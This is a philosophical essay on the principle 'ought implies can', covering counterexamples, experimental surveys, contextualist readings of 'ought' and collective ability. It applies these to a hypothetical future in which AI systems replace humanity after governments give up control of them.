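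Real compulsions may not be a problem for the principle. Vranas points out that smokers manage not to smoke on planes and that kleptomaniacs generally don't steal in front of a police officer. Their impulses are very hard to resist but not irresistible, so the principle leaves their duties in place. As an example of a truly irresistible impulse, he imagines a pyromaniac who starts fires at random whenever she smells a certain perfume. He compares her during these fits to a malfunctioning robot, to which the idea of obligation doesn't apply. We could stop her, as we would stop the robot, without thinking that she was breaking a duty. But killing a person is harder to justify than smashing a machine, which is why Graham's argument is strongest when the force is deadly.

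### Apologies that have to be sincere

Defenders could already answer older examples about feelings, such as G. E. Moore's observation that we tell people they ought to be ashamed of themselves, although nobody can feel shame at will. Bassford takes such remarks to be about how a person ought to be, not what they ought to do. Vranas adds that when we tell someone they ought to feel grateful, we may mean that they should express thanks now and try to become grateful over time.

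Alex King found a case that is harder to treat this way, because it concerns an act. *Counterexamples to ought implies can*, an unsigned summary of several of these disputes, gives her example of parents who tell their child to apologise to Grandma. The parents are right that the child ought to apologise, but on King's view an apology requires the appropriate feelings as well as the word "sorry". If the child can't summon those feelings, the child ought to apologise but is unable to.

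Defenders' best reply is probably that the child ought to say sorry now and try to mean it, both of which are possible. Most parents would accept that. But if King is right about apologies, defenders who give this reply must say that the child has no duty to apologise yet, which sounds wrong. Their other option is to deny that apologies always require feeling. A minister can apologise for something an earlier government did, and people don't usually ask whether the minister feels remorse. This reply works less well in the child's case, because Grandma wants the child to be sorry.

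### Whether ethics would do better without the principle

Wesley Buckwalter argued in 2020 that defenders' replies add up to a problem even if each is tolerable. He found seven places in ethics where the principle causes trouble and giving it up would be simpler. One comes from Adams, another from Stocker's example of the man, and a third from apologies for unavoidable harm.

Promises are a fourth. As *Counterexamples to ought implies can* also explains, Julia Driver showed that three plausible claims can't all be true:

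1. Whoever makes a promise has an obligation to keep it.
2. Whoever has an obligation to do something can do it.
3. People sometimes make promises that they can't keep.

Buckwalter would drop the second. Cicero dropped the first, holding that promises aren't binding when they are impossible to keep. Cicero's choice is defensible. Someone who promises to sell you a painting, not knowing that it burned the night before, owes you an explanation and your deposit, but it would be odd to say that he still owes you the painting.

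Buckwalter also cites the duties that come with roles. Bradley quotes Richard Feldman's remark that teachers ought to explain things clearly, and that incompetent ones may be unable to do so. A defender of the principle that ought implies can can treat this as a standard for good teaching, which a teacher can fall short of without breaking a duty. Moral dilemmas, such as that of a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning twins, also challenge the principle.

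His last argument is about disability and oppression. He suggests that if having duties is part of being a full moral agent, then a principle that cancels duties may imply that people with fewer abilities have lower moral standing. This is the least convincing of the seven arguments, because the principle cancels particular duties, and everyone lacks many abilities. For example, a lifeguard who can't perform surgery is as much a moral agent as a surgeon.

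Giving up the principle also creates a problem. Streumer used inability to explain why Jane has no reason to travel back in time and prevent slavery. Buckwalter allows that inability may often cancel a duty, but he then needs to say when it does. If it cancels a duty except when the inability is the person's own fault, Adams keeps his duty and Jane has none, but Stocker's blameless man loses his. Critics who think both Adams and Stocker's man keep their duties need a different rule for when inability cancels a duty.

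Buckwalter has a good answer to the objection that impossible duties would be useless. Someone who can't love everyone as much as they love themselves may still become kinder by trying to. He also cites Ruth Barcan Marcus, who thought that the possibility of conflicting duties gives us reason to arrange our lives and institutions to avoid such conflicts.

### Demands that nobody can meet

Lisa Tessman went further in *Moral Failure* (2015), arguing that some moral requirements bind people who can't meet them. She distinguishes negotiable requirements from non-negotiable ones. If you break a lunch date to take a stranger to hospital, the more important requirement replaces the other, and you can make it up to your friend. But when failing to meet a requirement would cause a loss that nobody should have to bear and nothing could make up for, she thinks the requirement still binds, even if every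 available choice violates it.

The standard example is Sophie in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, whom a Nazi officer forces to choose which of her two children will live. On a view like Tessman's, she is required to protect each child, so she can't avoid failing. Bassford's treatment of dilemmas suggests instead that, all things considered, she ought to save one child or the other, which she can do. This keeps the principle, but it can seem to trivialize the loss of the other child.

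A better reply to Tessman is that what happens to Sophie is as bad as anything could be, but she hasn't failed in any duty. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) discusses Sophie alongside Sophocles' Antigone, who buries her brother although King Creon has forbidden it. It notes that two other characters in the play in effect think that Antigone faces a terrible situation but not a dilemma, and someone could say the same of Sophie. Sophie would almost certainly feel that she had failed, but Brennan and Southwood allow that guilt can be appropriate even when a person did the right thing, so her feeling doesn't prove that she failed.

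### When earlier people made replacement unavoidable

The case of Adams matters most for AI, because people might make replacement unavoidable by their own choices. Suppose that until 2060 a few governments and companies could prevent it by keeping control of the AI systems that run their armies and power grids. In 2060 they knowingly give up that control permanently to stay ahead of their rivals. From then on nobody can prevent replacement, and it happens in 2090.

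On the ordinary principle, nobody has a duty after 2060 to prevent replacement. But the people who gave up control are in the same position as the man who boarded the plane to Seattle. If they had a duty to prevent replacement while they still could, they also had a duty not to throw away the means of doing so. They broke this second duty by giving up control in 2060, and on either version of the principle they are to blame for what foreseeably followed. On Bassford's version, they may even still have the first duty in 2061, although he applies his principle only to individuals and leaves open whether it holds for institutions.

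How much blame people deserve for making themselves unable to meet an obligation depends on what they knew and intended. Brennan and Southwood distinguish people who do this on purpose, people who do it knowingly but without intending it, and people who are merely negligent. A minister who wanted the handover to AI to be irreversible is worse than one who knew it would be and regretted it, and both differ from one who never asked whether it could be reversed.

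Other people have a much better excuse. A citizen who campaigned against the handover and lost resembles Stocker's man, and can complain that others made it impossible to do what ought to be done. Someone born in 2070 could never have prevented replacement, so even Howard-Snyder's version implies that they have no duty to prevent it. Only a view like Tessman's might leave them with a duty. She could say that a parent in 2080 is required to protect a child from replacement even though the parent can't, but that nobody would have to blame the parent.

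The people who gave up control would also acquire new duties. Adams can take Brown a bottle of wine the next day, but after 2090 there will be no humans left to apologise to or compensate, so those people must provide whatever they owe other humans before then. They might owe the public an honest account of what they did, and their best efforts to make replacement peaceful if it could otherwise be violent. A peaceful replacement would be a substitute that has to come in time, like the second copy of the rare book.

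Inability becomes an excuse only once replacement can no longer be prevented. Suppose an engineer says in 2055 that replacement will be unavoidable by 2060, and for that reason helps to bring that about. The engineer is like Adams buying his ticket at ten to five and explaining that he won't be able to meet Brown.

The exact date depends on what "can" means. Vranas defines it broadly, so even a small chance of preventing replacement in 2062 could be enough for the duty to remain. Brennan and Southwood require the act to be feasible, meaning that the person would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried, which could put the date earlier. But they don't count unwillingness as inability. A father may be so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed on Saturday instead of watching his daughter play hockey, but going is still feasible because he would get there if he tried. Likewise,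 preventing replacement is feasible for governments if they would probably succeed by trying, however unlikely they are to try.

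## What people mean by 'ought' when the thing cannot be done

Philosophers who argue about Adams and his missed appointment mostly rely on what sounds right to them. Since 2015, researchers have also asked members of the public about such stories. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, perhaps because "ought" has more than one meaning. If it does, "humans ought not to be replaced" could be true in one sense and false in another, even if nobody can prevent it.

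### Walter and the airport

Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri ran eight experiments with people in the United States, recruited online in groups of about 40. In the first, reported in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (2015), 80 people read about Walter, who promises to pick up Brown from the airport but then can't go, either because he has had a serious car accident or, in another version, because he has clinical depression. Participants chose the best of four statements, which paired "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". After the accident story, 80% chose the statement that Walter was obligated to pick Brown up but not physically able to. The figure for the depression story was 88%, but the accident story is the better test because only 32% of the depression group agreed that Walter was "literally unable" to go.

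Other stories produced similar results. In one, 98% of people said that a playground worker whose legs were suddenly paralysed "ought" to pick up some broken glass but couldn't, and 88% said so when the word was "duty". In another, 93% of 41 people said that a lifeguard who could reach only one of two drowning swimmers had a duty to rescue both.

Two versions of a story about a drowning girl come closest to the case of an unavoidable replacement. Michael is the only person near the pond she has fallen into. In one version his legs have been paralysed since birth, and in the other "no human could" swim fast enough to save her. In both versions, 95% of participants chose the statement that Michael ought to save the girl but isn't able to.

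In another experiment, 78% said that a paralysed Michael was morally obligated to save the girl, but 74% of those asked about the law said he had no legal obligation, so participants weren't just agreeing with anything that sounded dutiful. They also hardly blamed him. Buckwalter and Turri concluded that ordinary morality rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can". Cohen (2018), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, points out that this alternative needs careful wording. A lifeguard may deserve blame now for not saving a child who drowned an hour ago, although she can't save the child now. The obvious fix is to require only that she could have saved the child at the time.

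### The same stories with a different question

In *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) suspected that people were summarising the stories rather than judging them. In one story, Walter makes a promise and then has an accident. Even someone who thinks the accident ended his obligation could fairly summarise this as "obligated, but not able".

They gave 123 people the accident story with one of three sets of answers. With the original wording, 88% again chose "obligated, but not able". Just reversing the order, to "not able, but obligated", reduced that figure to 47.5%. When the choice was between "obligated, even if he is not able" and "not obligated, because he is not able", only 5% chose the obligation. In a second study, they asked people who had picked the original answer whether they meant that Walter still had the obligation after he became unable to fulfil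 it. Of the 31 who accepted that he was literally unable, 23 said no.

The team then reran four of the stories. They checked that readers understood that the person could not do the thing before asking whether, under these circumstances, the person was "still" obligated to do it.

| Story | Buckwalter and Turri: obligated but unable | Kurthy and colleagues: not obligated |
|---|---|---|
| Walter has a car accident | 80% | 99% of 127 people |
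| A playground worker is paralysed | 98% ("ought"), 88% ("duty") | 86% of 86 people |
| A lifeguard can reach only one swimmer | 93% | 79% of 42 people |
| A sudden paralysis stops Michael from saving the girl | 88% | 73% of 41 people |

The researchers removed the phrases "because he is unable" and "even if he is unable" from the playground story. The first phrase might have suggested a reason to people, but the share who denied the obligation barely changed, from 88% to 84%. Many of the people who still said "obligated" didn't clearly reject the principle. Some explained that the lifeguard should at least try to reach both swimmers, and others thought Michael's paralysis was fear that he ought to overcome.

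These results make it hard to accept the original figure for Walter as it stands. They are less informative about the two versions of the pond story that most resemble replacement, which the team didn't rerun. A man paralysed since birth could never have saved the girl, so people can't have meant that he was obligated until he lost the ability. They may have meant that he should try, or that it would be best if he saved her.

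### Whether blame drives the answers

Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, varied whether the inability was the person's own fault. Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon at a place half an hour's drive away. In one version, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11.45. Participants rated, from −50 to 50, how far they agreed that Adams still ought, at 11.45, to meet Brown at noon. In the breakdown version 68% disagreed, while 60% agreed when Adams had stayed at home.

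Henne and colleagues cite this experiment alongside Buckwalter and Turri's as evidence against "ought implies can", but the results conflict. Most of Buckwalter and Turri's participants said that Walter was obligated even though he wasn't to blame, while most of Chituc's said that Adams was not obligated when he was blameless. Chituc's results on blameless inability agree with those of Kurthy and colleagues. People who cause their own inability are therefore the harder case for the principle.

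Chituc's team examined blame in a second experiment, with 195 people. Participants read about Adams, whose car breaks down on the way to a train, where he has promised to advise his boss before a major decision. They rated whether he ought to keep the promise, whether he could and whether he was to blame. Among those who accepted that he couldn't, "ought" ratings rose slightly with blame (a correlation of 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match) but not detectably with ability (0.07). This suggests that people deny the duty because they want to excuse Adams, rather than because he can't fulfil it. But when Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed Chituc's third experiment in the same way, "ought" ratings were correlated with both blame (0.40) and ability (0.32).

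Neither analysis can settle much, because both include only people who had already accepted that Adams couldn't keep his promise. Their ability ratings therefore differed only in how firmly they said he couldn't. The correlation with blame is also ambiguous, since people may deny that Adams still has the duty in order to excuse him, or excuse him because they think the duty has lapsed.

An experiment by Moti Mizrahi, which Cohen discusses, counts against the idea that blame fully explains why people say "ought" in these cases. A professor has promised to see a student but gets locked in a classroom. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' agreement averaged 3.64 that he ought to keep his promise, 2.03 that he could, and 2.6 that he was to blame. Cohen replies that it was unclear whether the statements referred to the time before or after the door locked.

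Cohen also reports a follow-up by Michael Hannon to the story in which Adams stays at home. This time 70% agreed that at 11.45 Adams still ought to meet Brown. Hannon then asked people which of several statements best expressed their view, and 58% of those who had agreed chose the one saying that Adams ought to have met Brown and should have left earlier. By this count, at most about 29% of all participants believed in a continuing duty. The true share may be higher, because the statement expressing that view said that Adams was obligated to do "what is now impossible", and this paradoxical wording could have put some people off.

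Turri (2017), in *How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"*, proposed that "ought" both describes people's responsibilities and encourages them to act. Encouraging someone to do the impossible is pointless, but they may still have a responsibility to do it. He reported two experiments that support this theory and a third about which of the two functions is primary. The theory can explain why "ought" sounds wrong as advice to Walter in hospital, but it doesn't easily explain why nearly all of Kurthy's participants, who weren't advising anyone, denied that Walter still had a duty.

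### What a survey can show

Henne and colleagues argue that if "ought" entails "can" by its meaning, competent speakers should treat the two words as they treat "bachelor" and "male". Anyone who knows that Pat isn't male will deny that Pat is a bachelor. Yet one of Chituc's participants wrote, "Adams won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to", and many others agreed that he still ought to.

Cohen reasonably replies that truths about concepts can be hard to see, as defenders such as Vranas had said before anyone ran these surveys. For example, many people who understand decimals deny that 0.999... recurring equals 1, although it follows from what the notation means. But defenders who give this reply can't also say that the principle is obvious to anyone who understands the words. They could say instead that philosophers use "ought" in a special sense, but Henne and colleagues reasonably respond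 that they would then have to define that sense and show that it matters to the moral questions other people ask.

Surveys are evidence about what people mean and find plausible, but most people could be wrong about their duties. If 95% of respondents say that Michael ought to save a girl whom no human could reach in time, "ought" probably has a natural use in which that sentence is true. So someone who says we ought to prevent an unavoidable replacement isn't misusing English, though it's less clear that they are claiming anyone has a duty.

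### Whether "ought" only suggests "can"

Some philosophers think the connection between "ought" and "can" comes from how people talk to each other rather than from what the words mean. Hare held one version of this view, that "ought" presupposes "can" in the way "my cat is on the mat" presupposes that the speaker has a cat. *Recent experimental work on "ought" implies "can"* (2019), a review, counts the experiments as evidence against this version and against the view that "ought" entails "can".

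Alex King, in *'Ought Implies Can'*, argues against the principle by looking at how presuppositions behave, rather than by relying on surveys or counterexamples. A presupposition normally survives when we negate the sentence, so "my cat isn't on the mat" still takes for granted that the speaker has a cat. But someone who says that Taylor isn't obligated to help his mother doesn't take for granted that he can. They may say it because he is stuck in bed after an accident. Presuppositions also tend to survive in "if" clauses, but "if Taylor ought to help his mother, his sister ought to as well" doesn't assume that Taylor can help.

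Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that "ought" conversationally implicates "can", which means that it suggests "can" without saying it. Paul Grice, the philosopher who developed the idea of implicature, imagined telling a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage around the corner. The remark suggests that the garage is open, because otherwise it wouldn't help. But the speaker could add "unfortunately it's closed" and cancel the suggestion without self-contradiction. For Sinnott-Armstrong, advice works the same way. We can tell Adams that he ought to meet Brown but that, since he can't, he ought to call Brown instead. Sinnott-Armstrong also thinks that "ought" doesn't even suggest "can" when we use it to blame someone.

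King replies that once the speaker adds "since you can't", the first "ought" is no longer advice, so the example doesn't show that advice can be true when the person can't follow it. In some cases the inability seems to make the advice false. If someone tells you to open a window in a room that has none, it isn't true that you ought to open one. Sinnott-Armstrong would say that the adviser withdraws the remark because it is useless, without admitting that it is false. King compares this with advising someone to call the police and then learning that a friend has already called them. It's now plainly false that the person ought to call, but the adviser would probably just ask what else they could do. So an adviser's failure to admit a mistake doesn't show that the advice is still true.

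King also points out that people mostly use the principle in reverse, reasoning from "cannot" to "not obliged", as Ray did when he was tied to his chair. Implicatures don't support that kind of reasoning. Telling someone there is a garage nearby suggests that it is open, but nobody who finds it closed concludes that there is no garage.

People also reason this way when they are alone, with no listener to whom they could suggest anything. In King's example, a teacher called Nicole thinks that a silent student ought to speak up in class, until she discovers that he is mute. She is mortified and decides that her thought was false, not merely unhelpful. His muteness may not fully explain her reaction, because she also learns that his note-taking, which she had thought rude, was his way of following the class. But many simpler examples would make the same point.

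Sinnott-Armstrong can reply that inability often ends a duty, and that he denies only that it always does. King, who also rejects "ought implies can", allows that critics of the principle can say this. But they then need to explain why inability ends a duty when it does, and implicature can't explain that.

### Bradley's three senses

Bradley explains the conflicting judgements by treating "ought" like "tall". Michael Jordan, at 1.98 metres, is tall for an ordinary person but not for a basketball player, so whether "Jordan is tall" is true depends on the conversation. Philosophers call this kind of view contextualism. Bradley's version uses a theory from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, on which the meaning of "ought" depends on two things:

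- a set of live possibilities, which are the ones that count as open in the conversation;
- a ranking of those possibilities from better to worse.

"S ought to do A" then means that S does A in the best of the live possibilities. In a given conversation, "ought" implies "can" if and only if S can bring about all of those best possibilities.

Bradley thinks the purpose of the conversation helps determine which possibilities count. When people express an ideal, they consider the widest range of possibilities, including things that nobody can bring about. When they deliberate or give guidance, they consider only what the agent can do. When they assign blame, which he calls the "hypological" use, they leave out what the agent can't do, except when the agent is to blame for being unable to do it.

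He illustrates this with Vranas's example of a student who went to the cinema instead of writing a paper. It is 8.57, the paper is due at nine, and the professor says, "You should hand in your paper by nine." This is true as a statement of the ideal and as blame, but it is useless as guidance because nobody can write a paper in three minutes. If the student had instead spent the past month in a coma, it would still be true as a statement of the ideal, but not as blame.

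Other cases fit the same pattern. Aurelia, watching a man drown, might say, "I ought to save him, but I can't get past the sharks." Bradley takes this as a true and regretful remark about the best possibility. He also changes Hare's story of the gale so that the people on board had a plan but can't remember whether it was to land in France. They can sensibly wonder whether they ought to land there even if they are certain to.

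Bradley's view could also explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. People who said that Michael ought to save a girl whom no human could reach may have been expressing an ideal. The words "under these circumstances" would have led Kurthy's participants to use "ought" to give guidance. People who said that Adams, having stayed at home, still ought to go to lunch may have been blaming him. This is only a conjecture, since the surveys didn't ask people what they were using "ought" for.

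The blame sense is the least convincing part of the account. Bradley defends the exception for self-inflicted inability by saying that people are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of what they do. That explains why the student is to blame for the missing paper, but Vranas can agree and still deny that the student has a duty at 8.57, as he did for the man on the plane to Seattle.

A common objection to contextualism is that it makes real disagreements disappear. If the professor and the student mean different things by "ought", both can be right, yet they seem to disagree. Bradley replies that some apparent disagreements are misunderstandings. In others, people disagree about what to do, or about which sense of "ought" the conversation should use. The choice of sense needn't be trivial, since a student who gets the professor to talk only about what to do next may avoid blame. Bradley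 adds that once people have settled on a purpose and a standard, there may be a correct answer about which possibilities are live, and someone may have it wrong.

### "Humans ought not to be replaced"

The earlier example had three futures: humans continue (worth 100), peaceful replacement (60) and violent replacement (10). Suppose humanity can no longer bring about the first. In the ideal sense of "ought", we still compare all three, and since humans survive in the best one, "humans ought not to be replaced" is true. In the deliberative sense, we compare only the two futures humanity can still bring about, and the sentence is false because humans are replaced in both.

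In the blame sense, we can say that people ought to prevent replacement even when they can't, if they are to blame for being unable to. So in 2061 we can still say it of the governments that knowingly gave up control of AI in 2060, but we can't say it of someone born in 2070, who had no part in that decision.

Bradley's formula has an odd consequence. If humans are replaced in every live possibility, they are replaced in the best one, so in the deliberative sense they *ought* to be replaced. By the same reasoning, everyone who is certain to die ought to die. The natural fix is to say that "ought" gives guidance only where the live possibilities differ. Both live possibilities here include replacement, so "ought" gives no guidance on whether it should happen, but it does favour the peaceful kind. This fits Vranas's view that nobody can have an obligation that is impossible to violate.

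People who argue from inevitability can easily change the meaning of "ought" halfway through. They might say that nobody can prevent replacement, so it isn't true that we ought to prevent it, and therefore it isn't true that humans ought not to be replaced. The first conclusion follows in the deliberative sense. The second is false in the ideal sense if the example ranks the futures correctly. Bradley makes a similar objection to an argument about determinism, which says that if earlier causes fix everything people do, nobody could have acted differently, so nobody acts wrongly. He thinks it could still be true that people ideally ought to have acted differently.

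In the ideal sense, whether humans ought to continue depends on how the possible futures rank. Anyone who says that humans ideally ought to continue therefore has to defend their ranking. If peaceful replacement were worth 120, humans ideally ought to be replaced, whether or not anyone could prevent it. An even wider set of possibilities might include futures better than any in the example.

### Sidgwick, and what ought to be

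The distinction between the ideal and deliberative senses is much older than contextualism. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick separated a narrow sense of "ought" from a wider one. In the narrow sense, he couldn't conceive that he ought to do something he judged he couldn't do. In the wider sense, he might judge that he ought to know what a wiser person would know, or feel as a better person would feel, even if no effort of will could directly produce the knowledge or feeling. He thought we also use the wider sense in politics, where someone can say that their country's laws ought to be different without implying that any individual could change them alone.

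Sidgwick's political example is less extreme than an unavoidable replacement, because citizens acting together could change the laws. King goes further with examples such as "People ought to be able to live forever" and "Humans should never have existed", which both make sense even though nobody can do anything about either.

Sidgwick linked the two senses by holding that the wider "ought" sets a pattern which we ought, in the narrow sense, to imitate as far as possible. If he was right, people who can't prevent replacement might still have a duty to come as close as they can, perhaps by delaying it. But the option closest to an ideal isn't always the next best. If you can't swim all the way across a river, it's better to stay on the bank than to swim halfway. Likewise, a failed attempt to stop a peaceful replacement could make it violent.

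Later philosophers often distinguish what ought to be from what someone ought to do. Mark Schroeder gives the example of Larry, who has had a lot of undeserved bad luck. "Larry ought to win the lottery" may be true, but it doesn't mean that Larry ought to do anything. Brennan and Southwood made the same distinction when they said it ought to be the case that Adams and Brown meet at six, although Adams no longer ought to go.

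The distinction between what ought to be and what someone ought to do differs slightly from Bradley's. "Replacement ought to be peaceful" is about what ought to be and leaves open who should make it so. But someone could say it after ruling out every future in which humans survive, so it needn't express an ideal in Bradley's widest sense. "Humans ought not to be replaced" also leaves open who should act. Turning it into a duty requires naming who has that duty, and "ought implies can" then applies to them.

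### Is the ideal "ought" only a value judgement?

A sceptic might say that the ideal "ought" is just another way of calling something good or bad. King calls it the "it-would-be-better-if" ought, and on Bradley's account it picks out the best possibilities. If that's all it does, "humans ought not to be replaced" adds nothing to "it would be better if humans weren't replaced".

"Good" and the ideal "ought" aren't exact synonyms, as the differences Tappolet draws between value and duty help to show. Values come in degrees, but the ideal "ought" picks out only the top of the ranking. Peaceful and violent replacement both fall short of the future worth 100, so neither ideally ought to happen, and "ought" doesn't capture the 50-point difference between them. Peaceful replacement might also be good in absolute terms without being best, and so without being what ideally ought to happen.

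The ideal "ought" also differs from values in agglomeration. If p and q are each true in all the best possibilities, then "p and q" is true in all of them. So if p and q each ideally ought to be the case, "p and q" ideally ought to be the case too. Values don't combine like this, as Tappolet's example of marrying both Pierre and Paul showed. In this respect the ideal "ought" is more like a duty. But it doesn't produce the contradiction that the drowning twins did, because it can be true that the rescuer ideally ought to save both even though she can't.

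The ranking needn't be based on goodness, either. Bradley uses the ideal sense to explain why incompetent teachers ought to explain things clearly and why kleptomaniacs ought not to steal. A professional standard or a legal code can supply such an ideal, and a code can require things that wouldn't be best. Vranas's courthouse, where there ought to be no dogs even though nobody currently has a duty to remove them, may be another example. Someone who thinks replacement would violate humanity's rights could likewise mean more than that it would be worse, but they would have to say what those rights are and why they exist even if nobody can protect them.

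When the futures are ranked by how good they are, though, the sceptic is right about what matters most, because the ideal "ought" then follows from the ranking and the range of possibilities and doesn't give anyone a duty or an extra reason to act. Someone who thinks an outcome can't be bad unless a better one is attainable won't be persuaded by being told that it ideally ought not to happen. They will say that the unattainable future should never have been in the comparison.

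## Who would have to be unable: one person, a company or humanity

An engineer at an AI company can't prevent replacement alone, and neither can the company if its rivals carry on, but a dozen governments acting together might still be able to. "Ought implies can" rules out a duty only for the agent who can't fulfil it. So anyone who uses it to argue that there is no duty to prevent replacement has to specify who can't prevent it, and in what sense of "can".

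### "Cannot" and "will not"

An act is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. Both standards are very easy to meet. Brennan and Southwood point out that it is logically and physically possible for someone with no medical training to perform a successful brain operation. In *What 'We'?* (2015), Holly Lawford-Smith imagines a student whose flatmate has locked her in the bathroom on the day of a protest. A friend rings to say that she ought to be there, and she answers that she can't. It would be no use for the friend to reply that the laws of nature allow her to be at the protest.

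Every AI developer could resign tomorrow without breaking a law of nature, so people who say that nobody can prevent AI from replacing humans presumably mean that preventing it isn't feasible. Brennan and Southwood rejected defining a feasible act as one that is likely enough to happen, because of the case of a lazy father who would rather stay in bed than watch his daughter play hockey. Suppose there is a 1% chance that he tries to go, and a 99% chance that he gets there if he tries. The overall chance that he goes is only about 1%, but going is still feasible, because feasibility depends only on how likely he is to succeed if he tries. An overconfident amateur surgeon might be 99% likely to try an operation and 1% likely to succeed if he tries. The overall chance is the same, but the operation is infeasible.

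Much of the case for inevitability is about whether people will try to prevent the replacement. Sutton's third step, for example, is that researchers won't stop at human-level intelligence. That may be a safe prediction, but it doesn't show that they can't stop, just as predicting that the father will stay in bed doesn't show that he can't get up. Sutton's first step, that the world has no single government or consensus, is more plausibly a real obstacle.

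David Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, defends theories of justice that societies will probably never live up to. He grants that ought implies can, but denies that "won't" implies "can't". He says, for example, that he won't dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he easily could. He also imagines Bill, who is so selfish that he can't bring himself to take his rubbish to the kerb and dumps it instead. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, and he would succeed if he tried and didn't give up. His selfishness doesn't release him from the duty to dispose of his rubbish properly.

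Estlund argues that selfishness is no excuse even if it is part of human nature. He imagines a queue of people behind Bill, each with the same excuse. If the excuse fails for Bill, it fails for the next person too, and it still fails if the queue contains all of humanity. So if replacement is coming only because every developer is too ambitious to stop, "ought implies can" excuses none of them.

Southwood, who had written with Brennan about the lazy father, objected that the deliberative "ought" doesn't apply to people who can't bring themselves to act. In *Replies to critics*, Estlund (2020) answers that he means the moral "ought". That seems the right sense for deciding whether Bill has a duty, but his neighbours would be foolish to make plans that depend on him taking the rubbish out.

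### What "we" can do

Even when the meaning of "can't" is clear, "we can't stop it" can mean either that none of us can stop it alone or that all of us together can't. Brennan and Southwood warn against changing who "we" refers to between "we ought" and "we can".

Suppose only ten companies can build AI that could replace humans. If one quits, the other nine will carry on, so no company can prevent replacement alone. But the ten can prevent it together, because each can quit, and if all of them did, there would be no replacement.

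Bill Wringe's *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* describes a boat sinking close to land. The crew can get it ashore if the passengers who can swim jump out, but no single swimmer's jumping would be enough, and there is no time to hold a meeting. According to Wringe, if the swimmers stay aboard and the others drown, the swimmers can't claim that they had no duty to save the others because, as an unorganised group, they were unable to.

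The German army in 1940 is a harder case. Lawford-Smith argued that its soldiers couldn't have launched a coup against Hitler, because they had good reason to distrust each other and so couldn't coordinate. Wringe replies that they could have stopped him, in the sense that they would have succeeded if each had tried in the right way. He allows that fear and the danger of betrayal might still explain why they had no duty to do so.

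AI companies are somewhere between the passengers and the soldiers. They can talk openly, but a company that stops may lose its position if the others secretly continue, whereas a swimmer who jumps will reach the shore whatever the others do.

Stephanie Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, defines group ability in a way that covers groups as large as humanity. A group is able to produce an outcome if and only if each member is able to do their part in a pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it. Everyone who can touch their nose could do so at four o'clock next Tuesday, so humanity is able to bring this about, however unlikely that is. But fifty random philosophers aren't able to all hit the bull's-eye at darts tonight, because even if each threw towards it, they would all hit it only by a fluke.

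By this definition, humanity can prevent replacement for as long as AI development depends on people who are able to stop. Collins counts unused abilities like this one partly so that people can't claim to be unable when they are only unwilling. A defender of inevitability could fairly object that nobody knows how to get everyone to stop at once. That is a good reason to doubt that humanity will prevent replacement, but it is no reason to doubt the ability itself unless being able to do something together requires having a way to organise it.

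### Two doctors go golfing

Even if a group can do something, it may be hard to find anyone in it who has a duty to act. Estlund illustrates this with two doctors, Slice and Patch. Their patient will die, though not painfully, unless Slice operates and Patch stitches the wound. Surgery without stitches would make his death agonising. Each doctor is going golfing whether or not the other attends to the patient.

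Slice shouldn't operate, because nobody will stitch the wound. Patch shouldn't stitch, because there will be no wound. Yet it seems that the two of them wrong the patient. Estlund points out that three claims about the case can't all be true:

1. It is morally wrong if the patient is left to die.
2. If something is morally wrong, some agent had an obligation to act differently.
3. No agent in this case had an obligation to act differently.

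Estlund gives up the claim that every wrong involves an agent who broke an obligation. He proposes that there is a "plural requirement" that Slice operates and Patch stitches, which means that:

- if Slice operates, Patch is obligated to stitch;
- if Patch stitches, Slice is obligated to operate;
- it ought to be the case that both do their part.

He needs the last condition because the other two hold even when both doctors play golf. But he doesn't define the "ought" in it, except to say that it is neither an agent's obligation nor another plural requirement. A sceptic could say that this "ought" expresses only the undisputed claim that saving the patient would be better.

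Zofia Stemplowska objects that the doctors aren't able to save the patient together, because a doctor who knows the other won't turn up can't intend her own work as part of a joint rescue. Estlund answers with the example of two musicians who can't hear each other. Each plays one part of a duet in the slim hope that the other is playing too. If both are playing, it would be strange to say they played the duet unintentionally. He thinks the doctors likewise have the knowledge and skill they need, and lack only the will.

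Another way to resolve the puzzle is to find an obligation that the doctors broke. In any realistic version, Slice could call Patch and offer to operate if Patch will stay. If Slice doesn't, she has failed to do something she ought to have done. Estlund could stipulate that Patch would refuse, which would make the call pointless, but then Patch seems at fault for refusing.

Two AI companies could be in the same position as the doctors. If one stops alone, a more reckless rival might take the lead and make things worse, so perhaps neither ought to stop alone. But many companies would say they are willing to stop if the others do. If they mean it, they differ from Slice and Patch, who would each play golf whatever the other did. The companies lack a way to trust each other, but they can work on finding one.

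### Whether humanity can have a duty

Most philosophers in this debate agree that a company or a government can have duties, because it has a procedure for making decisions. Humanity has no such procedure, and they disagree about what this implies.

| | Is humanity able to do things? | Can it have duties? | What individuals ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawford-Smith | No | No | Take steps to form groups that can act |
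| Collins | Yes | No | Carry out duties of their own that arise from the problem |
| Wringe | Yes | Yes | Carry out duties that usually derive from humanity's |

Lawford-Smith argues that being able to do something means being likely to succeed if you try, and that it is hard to say what it would mean for an unorganised group to try. We also can't simply divide the group's supposed duty among its members. In one of her examples, three friends find a broken-down car that they could start only by pushing together. Two dislike the driver and refuse to help, so the third has no duty to push uselessly.

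Collins accepts that humanity has abilities, but argues that obligations exist to guide decisions and that humanity cannot make decisions. If all eight billion of us decided to halt climate change, we would have made eight billion separate decisions, each under the control of the person who made it. She imagines God or aliens ordering humanity through a giant loudspeaker to halt climate change, an order that no single listener could act on as it stands.

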